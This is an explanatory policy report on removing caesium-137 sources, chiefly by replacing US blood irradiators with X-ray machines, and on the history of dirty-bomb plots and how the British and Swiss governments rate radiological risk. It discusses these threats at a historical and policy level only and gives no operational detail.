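In practice, taxpayers bear much of the cost. NNSA's programme for removing unwanted sources has cost about $394 million since the 2014 financial year. In 2025, NNSA worked with 60 sites in 30 states that had volunteered to give up sources. The programme gets dangerous material out of storerooms, but it also rewards owners who wait for the government to remove it.

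GAO suggests charging buyers in advance for disposal, or limiting how long owners may keep a source they no longer use. The National Academies also recommended that financial guarantees for new sources cover end-of-life costs. Charging in advance would raise the purchase price for hospitals, although mostly by collecting earlier what somebody has to pay eventually. It would not cover old sources sold without the charge, so the government will probably have to keep removing those at public expense.

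When all these controls fail, someone may still find the source with a radiation detector. In October 2023, police in Houston used equipment from a federal programme to find four sources improperly discarded in a scrapyard. They secured all four before any material escaped.

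## Replacing caesium chloride irradiators with X-ray machines

X-ray machines can now irradiate blood without any radioactive material. Switching to one removes a strong radioactive source that could be stolen, or left behind when a hospital moves. The US government pays much of the cost of switching. It mainly wants to replace caesium chloride, because this salt dissolves in water, soaks into concrete and is very hard to clean up, as the contamination in Goiânia showed.

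### Why hospitals irradiate blood

Donated blood contains some of the donor's white blood cells. The recipient's immune system normally destroys them, but it may fail if it is weak or if the donor is a close relative with similar tissue. The donor's cells can then multiply and attack the recipient's body as if it were foreign. This condition, transfusion-associated graft-versus-host disease, is rare but usually fatal, according to Garrison, Itamura and colleagues in *Radiological Security Through Cesium Irradiator Replacement in the United States*.

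Radiation prevents the disease by damaging the white cells' DNA so that they cannot divide. Red cells have no DNA by the time they circulate, and most keep working. The FDA recommends 25 Gy at the centre of the blood container and at least 15 Gy everywhere else. A dose of 25 Gy is about four times the dose that killed the six-year-old girl at Goiânia, but the blood only needs to carry oxygen for a few weeks.

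In a caesium irradiator, the source sits inside heavy shielding, and a timer controls how long the blood is exposed to it. The source weakens as it decays, so each batch takes longer. If a batch takes five minutes when the machine is new, then after 15 years it takes

$$5 \times 2^{15/30.17} \approx 7.1 \text{ minutes}$$

An X-ray irradiator uses a high voltage to fire electrons at a metal target, which gives off X-rays. Each batch takes the same time to irradiate from year to year.

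X-rays from these machines penetrate less deeply than caesium's gamma rays because most of them carry much less energy than the gamma rays' 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV). About 65% of caesium's gamma rays pass through five centimetres of water without being absorbed or scattered, compared with about 43% of X-rays at 100 keV. X-rays from one side would therefore give the near edge of a blood bag a considerably higher dose than the far edge. Manufacturers even out the dose by using two X-ray tubes or turning the container.

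### From advice to a deadline

In 2005, Congress asked for a review of radioactive sources and what could replace them. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, responded in 2008 by recommending that the government start replacing caesium chloride soon and eventually eliminate all category 1 and 2 caesium chloride sources in the United States and, if possible, elsewhere.

The NRC had sponsored the study, but it chose to protect the sources rather than ban them. When it sent the advice to Congress, the NRC (2008) stressed its work with other agencies and manufacturers to make the devices more secure. In 2010 it published a draft policy on protecting caesium chloride sources. Bednarek and Iliopulos (2018) quote the advantages the NRC saw in caesium-137, including its single energy, long half-life and low cost.

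Protecting caesium sources with guards and alarms instead of banning them was defensible at the time, because X-ray machines were less reliable than they are now and a ban could have left patients without irradiated blood whenever a machine broke down. But the guards and alarms have to work for as long as a hospital keeps the source, and a caesium source still has half its original radioactivity after 30 years.

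In 2014 NNSA began paying owners to switch, through the Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project. The project removes and disposes of the old irradiator for free and pays up to half the price of an X-ray machine. It pays only after the old device is gone and the new one is working. This condition is sensible because an owner who bought a new machine and left the old one in a storeroom would increase the risk.

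The U.S. Code's *Acceleration of replacement of cesium blood irradiation sources*, enacted in 2018, sets the goal of eliminating caesium chloride blood irradiators in the United States by 31 December 2027. Participation is voluntary, and owners may keep their caesium irradiators. The Department of Energy's budget request for 2027, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, therefore overstates the law when it says Congress "mandated" the elimination of these machines. The law also covers only blood irradiators, although universities and hospitals use similar machines for research.

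In 2021, the National Academies again supported phasing out caesium chloride. But Kroc, Kosti and Ferguson (2023) point out in *The 2021 National Academies' Study on Radioactive Sources* that the Academies did not rank which sources to replace first or take the view that owning a source in categories 1 to 3 is an unacceptable risk to society.

### What switching costs a hospital

| | Caesium irradiator | X-ray irradiator |
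|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | Usually paid years ago | A new purchase, with up to half paid by NNSA |
| Maintenance | Few parts that wear out | X-ray tubes and cooling need regular upkeep |
| Throughput | Falls as the source decays | Steady, and higher according to NNSA |
| Downtime | Rare | More likely, though newer machines are more reliable |
| Disposal | At least $500,000 if the owner pays | No radioactive source to dispose of |
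| Liability and security | Owner must guard the source and may be liable for its misuse | No source to guard or lose |

The disposal figure comes from NNSA's *Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project*, a fact sheet for owners. An earlier guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) put the saving at $100,000–200,000 per irradiator.

Suppose an X-ray machine costs $300,000 and disposing of the old source costs $500,000. A hospital would pay $800,000 on its own, but only $150,000 under the project, which covers disposal and half the price of the machine. Free disposal is therefore probably worth more to most owners than the discount. It also gives them a reason to act before the end of 2027, when the law stops requiring NNSA to run the programme.

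NNSA is promoting the switch to X-ray machines, so its claims about their throughput and convenience deserve some caution. The National Academies also found that X-ray machines save money over their lifetime, in both blood and research work. NNSA paid for that study too, though an independent committee wrote it. A hospital with one irradiator may still reasonably worry more about a broken X-ray tube than about average costs, because it would need another source of irradiated blood until the machine is repaired.

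Removal also carries a risk of its own. The caesium release in Seattle, which cost $156 million, happened during one of NNSA's removals. According to NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026), the agency had completed 800 removals of radioactive devices across the country by the end of 2025. If Seattle was the only accident on that scale, its cost works out at

$$\frac{156 \text{ million}}{800} = \$195{,}000$$

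per removal. This is a substantial addition to the $500,000 that NNSA normally counts, but leaving the sources where they were would not have avoided it for ever, since somebody has to remove each one eventually.

### Will NNSA meet the deadline?

The Department of Energy reports that 389 of the country's 436 caesium blood irradiators had been removed by 31 December 2025, leaving 47. *Office of Radiological Security* (Hirsch, 2025), a presentation by the head of the NNSA office in charge, gives a total of 373 removed by 7 July 2025. NNSA thus removed 16 more in just under six months. At that pace, it would remove the last one around the end of May 2027, seven months early.

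The contract figures are less encouraging. In July 2025, 91% of the blood irradiators had been removed or were under contract for removal. By February 2026 this had risen to 94%, leaving about 26 machines whose owners had not signed. The increase amounts to about 13 machines in seven months. At that rate, the last owners would not sign until about April 2027, though this date is very rough because both percentages are rounded. NNSA says each removal takes months to years of planning. The remaining owners may also be the least willing, since they have turned down the same offer for more than a decade.

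NNSA says it is on track to meet the deadline. It will probably come very close, but a few caesium irradiators could easily remain afterward, depending as much on individual owners as on NNSA.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The department has asked for 25% less for radiological security in the 2027 financial year ($193 million instead of $258 million). It says this is enough because extra money from 2026 will pay for work in 2027. Removing all 47 remaining blood irradiators at $500,000 each would cost about $24 million, though the same budget also pays for security at other sites and work abroad.

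Research irradiators will take longer. By July 2025 NNSA had eliminated 273 of them, and 61% of the total had either gone or were under contract. The number outside the programme was therefore at least

$$\frac{273}{0.61} \times 0.39 \approx 175$$

or nearly seven times the number of blood irradiators without a contract in February 2026. It is a minimum because some of the 61% were still in place. NNSA plans to eliminate or replace 70 devices in the 2027 financial year. At that rate, 175 research irradiators would take two and a half years even if NNSA removed nothing else. The United States could meet the 2027 goal in full and still have a large stock of caesium chloride in universities and hospitals.

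South Carolina became the 13th state or territory without high-risk caesium-137, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026). North Dakota became the 14th in July 2026, after a team removed the state's last irradiator from a university (NNSA, 2026).

### Evidence from blood, cells and animals

The case for switching is strongest for blood irradiation, where the National Academies treat X-rays and caesium as equivalent. The comparison is fairly simple, because a laboratory can irradiate similar bags of blood in both machines, then check whether the white cells can still divide and whether the red cells survive storage equally well. Hospitals also use the same target dose for both machines. The National Academies name user preference, rather than doubt about the treatment, as the main remaining obstacle.

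Replacing caesium irradiators is harder in research because experiments have different aims. A laboratory may want to kill cells in a dish, slow a tumour or destroy a mouse's bone marrow before transplanting new cells. A thin layer of cells is the easiest case, since even low-energy X-rays pass through it. The lower energy matters more in animals because bone absorbs low-energy X-rays more strongly than soft tissue does. The same displayed dose may therefore do more damage in and around bone than caesium radiation would. Researchers can't assume that a mouse will survive the same dose of X-rays as of caesium radiation.

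Switching to X-rays can also make new results hard to compare with old ones. If a laboratory has used caesium for 20 years and its results change after it buys an X-ray machine, it has to work out whether the biology or the radiation is responsible. Garrison and colleagues describe how some hospitals and universities run both machines side by side for weeks or months before they give up the caesium. This takes staff time that a small laboratory may not have. The National Academies therefore recommended that NNSA work with other federal agencies to support studies of whether the two machines give equivalent results, and publish the findings widely. They also suggested developing X-ray machines with an average energy of at least 600 keV, close to that of caesium's gamma rays, which would remove much of the difference between the two kinds of radiation.

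In 2018 the University of California was replacing more than 90% of the irradiators at its ten campuses and five medical centres, most of them used for research. Garrison and colleagues take this as a sign that many biological studies can use X-rays instead. That is probably right, but a decision to switch when the government pays half the price is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. It also provides little evidence about experiments that used the remaining irradiators. In its fact sheet, NNSA promises results "equivalent, or better" than those from caesium, which is fair for blood irradiation but too confident for research as a whole.

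### Other countries and unreliable power

France and Norway replaced their caesium blood irradiators with X-ray machines during the 2010s, and Japan replaced most of its. The American project has since influenced other countries. Hirsch reports that Switzerland removed its caesium blood irradiators in 2024, and that Britain has a programme called Operation Fieldfare to dispose of radioactive material from hospitals and research sites. These are all rich countries with reliable electricity, so their experience is only a partial guide for the rest of the world.

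Unlike a caesium source, an X-ray tube needs a steady supply of electricity to produce radiation, so a hospital that loses power every day may not be able to irradiate blood when a patient needs it. Repairs can also take much longer where the nearest trained engineer is in another country.

The best evidence of what can go wrong comes from cancer treatment, where hospitals in some poorer countries replaced cobalt machines with linear accelerators, which produce radiation electrically. The National Academies found that patient care sometimes suffered because the hospitals lacked trained staff, money or suitable infrastructure. Their case studies covered Ethiopia, Ghana, Guatemala, Nigeria, Senegal and Zambia. X-ray machines for blood are far simpler than linear accelerators, so blood services may have milder problems. Still, a failed switch could cause immediate and nearly certain harm to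 patients to prevent an attack that may never happen.

The National Academies concluded that the decision should depend on local conditions. Where a hospital can't support an X-ray machine, they recommended better security for the existing source, help with infrastructure, and research into machines that can withstand power cuts. This seems right, provided the better security lasts after foreign funding ends.

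Lebanon's last caesium blood irradiator left the country in 2026 (NNSA, 2026), so a country with severe power shortages can give up these machines. How well its blood services cope over the following years will be a better test of the change than the removal itself.

### Calibration, which still needs caesium

Radiation detectors have to be checked against a source whose dose rate is known, and many standards for this are based on caesium-137. It gives off gamma rays of a single energy, in a range that matters for protecting workers and the public. It also weakens by a predictable 2.3% a year, so a laboratory that has measured its source once can calculate the dose rate on any later date. An X-ray tube instead produces a spread of energies, and its output can drift.

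In 2021 the National Academies found no obvious substitute for caesium chloride in calibration and no research under way to find one. They urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to start that research at once. In 2025 an international group of measurement specialists recommended that laboratories test X-rays as a reference and continue to study high-energy X-ray systems. *Perspective on Cesium-137 Supply* (Hope, 2026) reports that laboratories still have no replacement.

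The supply of strong caesium sources is shrinking. Blood irradiators were the largest market for them, so the switch to X-rays reduced demand, and Hope says that manufacturers have broadly stopped supplying new ones for calibration. Some laboratories have sources that are now almost too weak to use. They can try to get a capsule from a dismantled irradiator, but fewer than 20 are available, which is not enough for every laboratory that wants one. Hope works for a company that makes calibration equipment and has an interest in keeping caesium available, but a shortage is what one would expect when the main customers leave a small market.

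New caesium sources for calibration hold the material in a ceramic, which does not dissolve the way the chloride does. This reduces the contamination problem while keeping caesium's advantages. But based on the dimensions Hope gives, a ceramic source takes up about ten times the volume of a chloride source of the same activity, and calibration works best when the source is close to a single point. The ceramic sources now on sale are also weaker than many of the old sources, so they cannot test instruments at the highest dose rates.

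Hope proposes passing old capsules from one calibration laboratory to another until a substitute is ready, instead of disposing of them. This would keep some caesium chloride in use for years, but in far fewer places than when hospitals across the country used it to irradiate blood. Calibration has the strongest case for an exemption, because police and fire crews need accurate detectors to recognise a dirty bomb.

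## Who has tried to use radioactive material, and what stopped them

Despite the thefts and weak controls, nobody has carried out a dirty bomb attack. An attacker would need access to radioactive material, the ability to make a weapon and deliver it, and a motive, according to the National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024). Most of the people in the public record had the motive and little else, though a few also had the material.

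### Chechnya and Moscow, 1995–1999

The strongest evidence comes from Chechnya, which was fighting for independence from Russia in the mid-1990s. *The Potential for Radiological Terrorism by al-Qaeda and the Islamic State* (Eisenstadt and Mukhlis, 2016) describes three incidents there and in Moscow.

In 1995, Chechen separatists contacted a Russian television station and threatened to set off a dirty bomb with caesium that lay buried in a Moscow park. The authorities later recovered radioactive material. The separatists had obtained a source and got it into the capital, which is further than almost anyone else has gone. It is unclear why they stopped there. They may have lacked a working device or wanted only publicity. Publicity seems more likely, because a group that meant to contaminate the park had no reason to tell journalists where to look.

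Three years later, Chechen security forces found a radiological dispersal device beside a railway line near Grozny, the Chechen capital. This is probably the closest anyone has come to an attack, since somebody had apparently built a device and put it in place. It is unclear who did this or whether the device would have worked.

In 1999, two people tried to steal a container of radioactive material from an industrial site in Grozny. One died and the other went to hospital with radiation sickness. Nobody has shown what they wanted it for. They may have been planning an attack, but many thieves who take radioactive material want scrap metal or something to sell.

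All three incidents happened in or around a war, when Russian and Chechen officials had reasons to make each other look dangerous or incompetent. The evidence is strongest for the Moscow case, because the separatists made the threat publicly and the material was found.

### Far-right cases

In December 2008, a woman in Maine shot her husband, James Cummings, while he slept. Investigators who searched the house found radioactive material, parts for a dirty bomb and literature on how to make one. Cummings was a neo-Nazi and was reportedly furious that Barack Obama had won the presidential election. Officials said the material had posed no threat to the public, so he was probably far from having a weapon that could cause much contamination. But no authority had intervened while he was collecting it, and the police found it only because they were investigating his death.

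Police in Tampa, Florida, made a similar discovery in 2017, when they went to a flat where one tenant had killed two others. They found explosives and traces of radioactive material belonging to Brandon Russell, the leader of a neo-Nazi group called Atomwaffen Division. The amounts of radioactive material were probably insignificant. Russell went to prison for five years over the explosives, and prosecutors did not charge him over the radioactive material. The discovery is weak evidence of a radiological plot, but the combination of explosives, radioactive material and neo-Nazi ideology was a good reason to investigate one.

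The third American case, Glendon Scott Crawford's X-ray plot, ended differently because people he had asked for money reported him. Cummings and Russell also had ties to people who shared their views, and both allegedly talked about their plans, but nobody who heard them got the authorities to act in time.

Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist, wrote about radiological weapons in his manifesto. In 2011 he killed 77 people with a car bomb and guns.

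The National Academies are more worried about the American far right than these few cases might suggest. They report that accelerationists, extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society, have recruited military personnel and targeted critical infrastructure, including nuclear facilities. Some of these groups may therefore gain useful access or skills, but this isn't evidence that any of them is planning to disperse radioactive material.

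### Plans without material

Al-Qaeda's interest in radiological weapons is well documented, but there is no good evidence that it ever had one. In 2002 US authorities arrested José Padilla, an American convert to Islam who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, and accused him of plotting to build a dirty bomb. He is not known to have obtained any radioactive material. The government held him for more than three years as an "enemy combatant" and then tried him on other terrorism charges. A jury convicted him in 2007, but no court has ever tested the dirty bomb allegation.

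The case against Dhiren Barot, a British convert, is firmer. British police arrested him in 2004, and he later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to murder. He had planned several attacks on paper, including a dirty bomb. Like Padilla, he is not known to have had any radioactive material, and he was still looking for support when police arrested him. It is unclear whether he would have gone ahead with the radiological plan, since his other plans relied on things that are much easier to get.

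Other evidence about al-Qaeda is thinner. Coalition forces in Afghanistan recovered plans for a dirty bomb in 2003, according to Eisenstadt and Mukhlis. A captured member, Abu Zubaydah, reportedly told interrogators that the group had built one. Nobody has found it, and his claim deserves little weight on its own because the CIA tortured him. Midhat Mursi, the group's specialist in unconventional weapons, reportedly worked on an idea for a dispersal device before a drone strike killed him in Pakistan in 2008.

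### A filmed scientist and the cobalt in Mosul

After Islamic State's attacks in Paris in November 2015, investigators learned that people connected to the attackers had secretly filmed a man who worked in Belgium's nuclear industry. Eisenstadt and Mukhlis describe him as a scientist at the Belgian Nuclear Research Center, while the National Academies call him a senior official with access to sites that held enough highly enriched uranium for several nuclear bombs.

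The video shows that the group was interested in him, but not why. The group might have planned to kidnap him and demand radioactive material, or to get into a nuclear site. Some journalists speculated about an attack on a power plant. Eisenstadt and Mukhlis thought the video seemed to confirm fears that Islamic State was interested in a dirty bomb, but they called the evidence "largely circumstantial". That is the better description of the video, since the group used guns and explosives in Paris.

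In August 2014, an insider sabotaged the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium, a separate incident that is sometimes mentioned alongside the video. No radioactive material escaped, but the damage was expensive and the authorities never identified the saboteur. Nothing public connects the sabotage to Islamic State, but it is evidence that an insider can do serious damage at a guarded site without being caught.

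Mosul is the most puzzling case. Islamic State captured the Iraqi city in June 2014 and held most of it for about three years, which gave the group access to a cache of cobalt-60, the substance that killed scrap workers near Bangkok and in Delhi. The group reportedly also obtained 40 kilograms of nuclear material from laboratories at Mosul University, though weight is a poor measure of radioactivity. There is no sign that Islamic State used the cobalt, even though it had already used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria and so had no principled objection to unconventional weapons.

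The group may not have known what it had. It may have known but been afraid to handle the cobalt, or lacked anyone who could. It may also have seen little point in contaminating territory it wanted to govern, though this would not explain why it made no attempt to use the cobalt elsewhere. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. The case shows that physical access to a strong source is not enough to carry out an attack, even for a violent group with money, time and a city to work in.

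### How many plots there have been

The most widely cited count comes from the terrorism researchers Gary Ackerman and Michelle Jacome. According to the Stimson Center, they found 55 incidents from 1996 to 2016 in which violent non-state groups or individuals used or planned to use radioactive sources. That is about 2.6 a year.

The figure includes plans as well as use, and it is not limited to dirty bombs, so somebody who thought about poisoning a colleague could count as much as somebody who built a device. It starts a year too late to include the buried caesium in Moscow, and it leaves out anything done by a state. Most of the 55 incidents are much less well known than the cases described here. The count shows that interest in radioactive material has been persistent but rare. It is far smaller than the IAEA's count of 730 thefts and attempted thefts, so the great majority of thefts probably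 have nothing to do with terrorism.

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, has recorded more than 80 attacks on nuclear facilities since 1963. According to the National Academies, malicious attackers rather than protesters carried out most of them. Adding this figure to the earlier one would be wrong, because it counts attacks on buildings, and very few people who attack a nuclear site are trying to collect material for a dirty bomb.

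### Two European incidents in April 2026

In June 2026, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer hypothetical. Europe needs to respond*. The article argued that two radiological incidents, hours apart on 17 April, should end any doubt about the threat. One was the false alarm at Kensington Gardens in London, where the Metropolitan Police found nothing hazardous. The other was at Medyka, a crossing on Poland's border with Ukraine, where guards found a radioactive banknote.

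The Polish Border Guard's account differs from the Atlantic Council's. *Napromieniowana waluta na zakup auta* ("Irradiated currency for buying a car"; Siwicki, 2026) reports that guards stopped the traveller on 15 April, two days before the London alarm. She was a 54-year-old Ukrainian who set off a radiation detector as she walked into Poland with $9,900, which she said was for a car. One $100 note gave a reading 1,905 times the natural background. The Atlantic Council describes this as 1,905 times the "permissible threshold", which is a more alarming claim. The note was contaminated with a substance that doctors use in treatment. The guards put the note in a special container, consulted Poland's atomic energy agency and sent the woman back to Ukraine with her money. In December 2025 they had turned back a Polish man with a contaminated $100 note in similar circumstances.

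Siwicki mentions no criminal charge or suspected plot. Since the substance has a medical use, the note was most likely contaminated in a hospital or by a patient, although two such notes in five months would justify asking where they came from. Neither April incident was a radiological attack, and the London one involved no radioactive material. The Atlantic Council's argument about detection is stronger. The equipment at Medyka that found the note belongs to a network that the United States paid for, and Europe would need to replace it if American funding stopped.

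### The reported Iranian plan of November 2026

The most serious recent allegation is against a state, Iran, which has been at war with the United States and Israel since 28 February 2026. On 16 November, Lillis, Cohen and colleagues (2026) reported in CNN's *US intel indicates Iran developing plans to potentially detonate a dirty bomb* that Iran was developing plans to attack senior members of the Trump administration in Washington with a dirty bomb or a chemical weapon. They cited seven unnamed US officials.

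People familiar with the intelligence thought that Iran was giving itself options and had no evidence that it had decided to attack. Two sources called the planning very specific and said it included locations and targets. But officials disagreed about whether Iran could or would carry out such a plan, and whether it had the people in place. O'Connor adds that the intelligence included Iranian "chatter" about bomb-making materials hidden in the United States. That could mean ordinary explosives, so it does not establish that Iran had any radioactive material there.

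The White House responded that there were "no credible threats to the homeland" at that time (Backus, 2026, *White House says "no credible threat" after Iran dirty bomb report*). The next day a reporter asked President Trump whether Iran was planning to detonate a dirty bomb in the capital. He nodded and said "We're looking into it" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says US taking seriously report of possible Iranian dirty bomb plot*). The two statements are compatible if the White House meant that no attack was imminent, but they gave the public little idea of how worried to be.

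Iran's mission to the United Nations called the allegations false and fabricated, and said that Iran regards any use of chemical weapons as illegitimate. A foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of inventing a pretext for escalating the war. On 18 November, Walsh and Keating (2026) wrote in *Prez says government takes report of Iranian plans for dirty bomb* that the *Washington Post* had not independently confirmed CNN's reporting.

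Nobody outside the two governments can check any of this, and both have an interest in what the public believes. American officials may want to build support for the war or warn Iran off, and Iran would deny the plan whether or not it was real. On the public evidence, the alleged plan is similar to those of Padilla and Barot, in which nobody is known to have had any radioactive material, although a state could get material much more easily than they could.

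The choice of weapon is also odd if the aim was to kill particular officials, because the explosive would do the killing and an ordinary bomb would work just as well. The radioactive material would make more sense if Iran also wanted to close part of Washington and frighten the country.

### Why nobody has carried out an attack

Researchers and officials offer several explanations for why there have been plots but no attacks. Each implies a different pattern among the known cases.

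| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Case that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Sources are hard to get | Plots end before anyone has material | Barot |
| The material endangers the attacker | Thieves fall ill, or groups leave strong sources alone | The 1999 theft in Grozny |
| Conventional weapons are easier | People who consider radioactive material use bombs and guns | Breivik |
| The political gain is doubtful | Groups make threats but do not carry them out | The buried caesium in Moscow |
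| Police stop plots | Arrests before an attack, often after a tip-off | Crawford |
| Luck | Plots end for reasons unrelated to security | Cummings |

Many plots probably never get past planning because sources are hard to get. That cannot be the whole explanation, because people with no resources have obtained very strong sources by accident, as scrap collectors did at Goiânia and Samut Prakarn. Controls are also weak in many countries. The Stimson Center reports that only 114 countries had committed to the IAEA's guidance on importing and exporting sources by 2018, while 161 of the 163 countries that reported any trade from 2015 to 2018 traded in radiological goods. If control of sources were the main obstacle, we would expect an attack in at least one country where control is poor. There has been none, and in Mosul a group that already had a source did not use it.

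The danger of handling a strong source could help to explain Mosul. The 1999 theft and the accidents that killed scrap workers show that this danger can stop people who are careless or badly informed. It is a less convincing explanation for groups that recruit suicide bombers, who might accept a fatal dose if they could finish the attack before they became too ill. The danger also wouldn't stop someone like Cummings, whose material was apparently too weak to threaten anybody.

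The availability of conventional weapons explains more of the record than any other factor. Eisenstadt and Mukhlis point out that explosives are easy to obtain, many people know how to use them, and their effects are fairly predictable. Nobody has experience of a dirty bomb attack, so a group that chose one would be taking a large risk with its money and members, and the bomb would probably kill no more people than an ordinary one. This explanation holds for groups with very different beliefs and in countries with very different controls. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to mine uranium and hire Russian nuclear scientists, ended up attacking the Tokyo underground in 1995 with a nerve agent, which was not a conventional weapon but was one the cult could make.

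This explanation assumes that most terrorists care more about killing people than about economic damage. That seems true of the attackers in Paris and of Breivik, but it may not be true of every future group. A group that wanted to cause disruption instead of deaths might still prefer a dirty bomb, since an ordinary explosion cannot close a district for months. Eisenstadt and Mukhlis expect groups such as Islamic State to remain tempted for this reason.

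Doubts about political gain matter most to organisations that have something to lose. A separatist movement that contaminated Moscow might have lost foreign sympathy and provoked an even harsher war, whereas threatening to do so brought publicity at much less risk. States have a further reason for restraint, because investigators may be able to trace the material to them. Walsh and Keating report that President Trump said that if Iran attacked the United States it would "pay a price the likes of which no country has ever paid before". But the National Academies warn that some groups, including Islamic State and American accelerationists, want retaliation because they hope to start a wider war.

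Policing clearly stopped Barot and Crawford, and it may have stopped Padilla. It is harder to credit the police with the overall absence of attacks, because in the two American cases where a plotter or suspect had radioactive material of his own, they found it while investigating a killing. The effect of radiation detectors is just as hard to judge. The Atlantic Council reports that an American federal programme has given 48,000 detectors to emergency services in 14 urban areas and that no European city has anything comparable. Neither the United States nor Europe has had an attack, so the comparison can't show that the detectors prevented one. They may still deter people who never come to anyone's attention and so wouldn't appear in any count of plots.

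The Stimson Center's own explanation is that "we have been lucky". Luck is difficult to test, but the count of 55 incidents helps to show how much of it would have been needed. Suppose each incident had the same independent chance $p$ of ending in a dirty bomb attack. The probability that none of them did is

$$(1-p)^{55}$$

If $p$ were 10%, this probability would be only 0.3%, so we can be fairly confident that the typical plot had a much smaller chance of success. If $p$ were 5%, it would be 6%, which would be lucky but not astonishing. If $p$ were 1%, it would be 58%, and the absence of attacks would need no luck at all. Yet even at 1%, with 2.6 incidents a year, we should expect an attack about once every

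$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 2.6} \approx 38 \text{ years}$$

Real plots vary too much for a single value of $p$ to describe them. Many of the 55 probably had no chance of success, while the device beside the railway near Grozny may have had a good one. Still, the calculation shows that three decades without an attack are consistent with a risk that is small each year but far from negligible over a lifetime.

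## How governments rate the risk

Governments divide public money between preparing for dirty bombs and preparing for floods and power cuts, which are far more likely. To compare such different dangers, many governments keep a national risk register, which shows on one grid how likely each event is and how much harm it would do. Officials use the register to decide which equipment to buy and which emergencies to rehearse.

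### How a risk register works

Officials begin by writing a scenario. In Britain this is the "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of an event once they have ruled out highly unlikely extremes. The department responsible for the risk then estimates how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do, and experts from inside and outside government challenge those estimates. An internal document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows that departments fill in a standard spreadsheet, and that one of the expert groups deals only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

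Records of past floods help officials estimate how likely the next one is. For an attack, officials judge whether anyone intends to carry it out, whether the attackers would be capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 register, explains that they combine these judgements into a percentage, then convert it into a score.

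| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario happening at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The likelihood scale is logarithmic, with each step up meaning an event is roughly five times as likely. This lets events that differ in likelihood by a factor of a hundred fit on one page. The impact scale is also logarithmic and covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage, disrupted services and changes in public behaviour.

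Officials rate the likelihood of attacks over two years and of accidents and natural hazards over five, because threats from people change faster. An attack with a 3% chance over two years therefore gets the same score as a flood with a 3% chance over five, although the attack is two and a half times as likely in any one year (about 1.5%, compared with about 0.6% for the flood).

### The Swiss dirty bomb scenario

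Switzerland assesses the dirty bomb as a separate risk and publishes its reasoning. The Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP, or BABS in German) describes three versions of each danger and scores only the middle one, which should be serious but still plausible. For the dirty bomb, the mildest version is a silent contamination with no explosion, and the most extreme is a bomb at an event with more than 30,000 people.

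BABS's *Anschlag mit Dirty Bomb* (2026) ("Dirty bomb attack") describes the middle version, in which terrorists set off a bomb outside a city's main railway station during the Friday rush hour. The explosion kills 20 people. Another ten die in the crush and in traffic accidents, and 55 have life-threatening injuries or illness. Nobody gets acute radiation syndrome, and BABS expects no detectable rise in cancer. About 10,000 people need somewhere to stay for days or weeks, parts of the station stay shut for weeks or months, and recovery takes around three years.

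The next step is to turn the harm into money. BABS estimates 5 billion Swiss francs for the response and damage to property, and 8 billion for lost economic output. BABS's *Methode zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026) ("National risk analysis methodology") values each death at 7.4 million francs, so the deaths add

$$30 \times 7.4 \text{ million} = 222 \text{ million francs}$$

That brings the total to about 13.2 billion francs, of which the deaths make up less than 2%. (The full total should be somewhat higher, since BABS also puts a price on other kinds of harm.) The horizontal axis of the Swiss grid is logarithmic, with marks from 1 billion to 1,000 billion francs. The scenario therefore belongs at least

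$$\frac{\log_{10} 13.2}{\log_{10} 1000} \approx 0.37$$

of the way between those marks. If the true cost were three times as high, the entry would move to just over halfway.

The vertical position shows how plausible experts consider an attack, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rate plausibility because the likelihood of a deliberate act is hard to determine, according to FOCP's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025*. They consider how far a perpetrator has the intent and ability to carry out the attack, and whether it is technically and organisationally feasible. FOCP defines the risk as plausibility multiplied by damage. A plausibility of 4 does not mean that an attack is twice as likely as one rated 2, so the product helps to rank attacks against each other but can't give an expected yearly loss. FOCP sensibly keeps attacks on a separate grid from natural and technical hazards.

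The death toll is also open to question. The ten deaths outside the blast depend partly on panic, which researchers rarely find in real disasters. But BABS does not appear to count frail people who would die because of the evacuation. At the rate Sandia assumed for New York, one death for every 130 people evacuated, moving 10,000 people would cause about 77 deaths. Adding these would more than triple the death toll but raise the monetary total by only about 4%.

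### Where radiological attack has its own rating

Seven of the 11 deliberate dangers on the Swiss grid are CBRN attacks, and each has its own entry. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, groups CBRN attacks into three entries. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a local emergency planning body, divides them in its own register into smaller, medium and larger attacks, whatever the substance. The grid in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates the impact of one of the three national entries as catastrophic, one as significant and one as limited.

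A dirty bomb is hard to place in this arrangement because it would probably be one of the smaller attacks by deaths but could be one of the larger by cost. The public version does not show which entry covers it, so people outside government can't tell how likely officials think it is. In the 2023 register, officials rated a larger-scale CBRN attack as catastrophic, with a likelihood of 1–5%, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. That figure also covers attacks with nerve agents and germs, so it is not the likelihood of a dirty bomb.

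British officials do list some radiological risks separately. An attack on a nuclear site that releases radiation has its own entry, and the Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack* describes such an attack as extremely unlikely. UKHSA, the country's health security agency, lists deliberate attacks involving radiation separately among the nationally assessed risks it prepares for.

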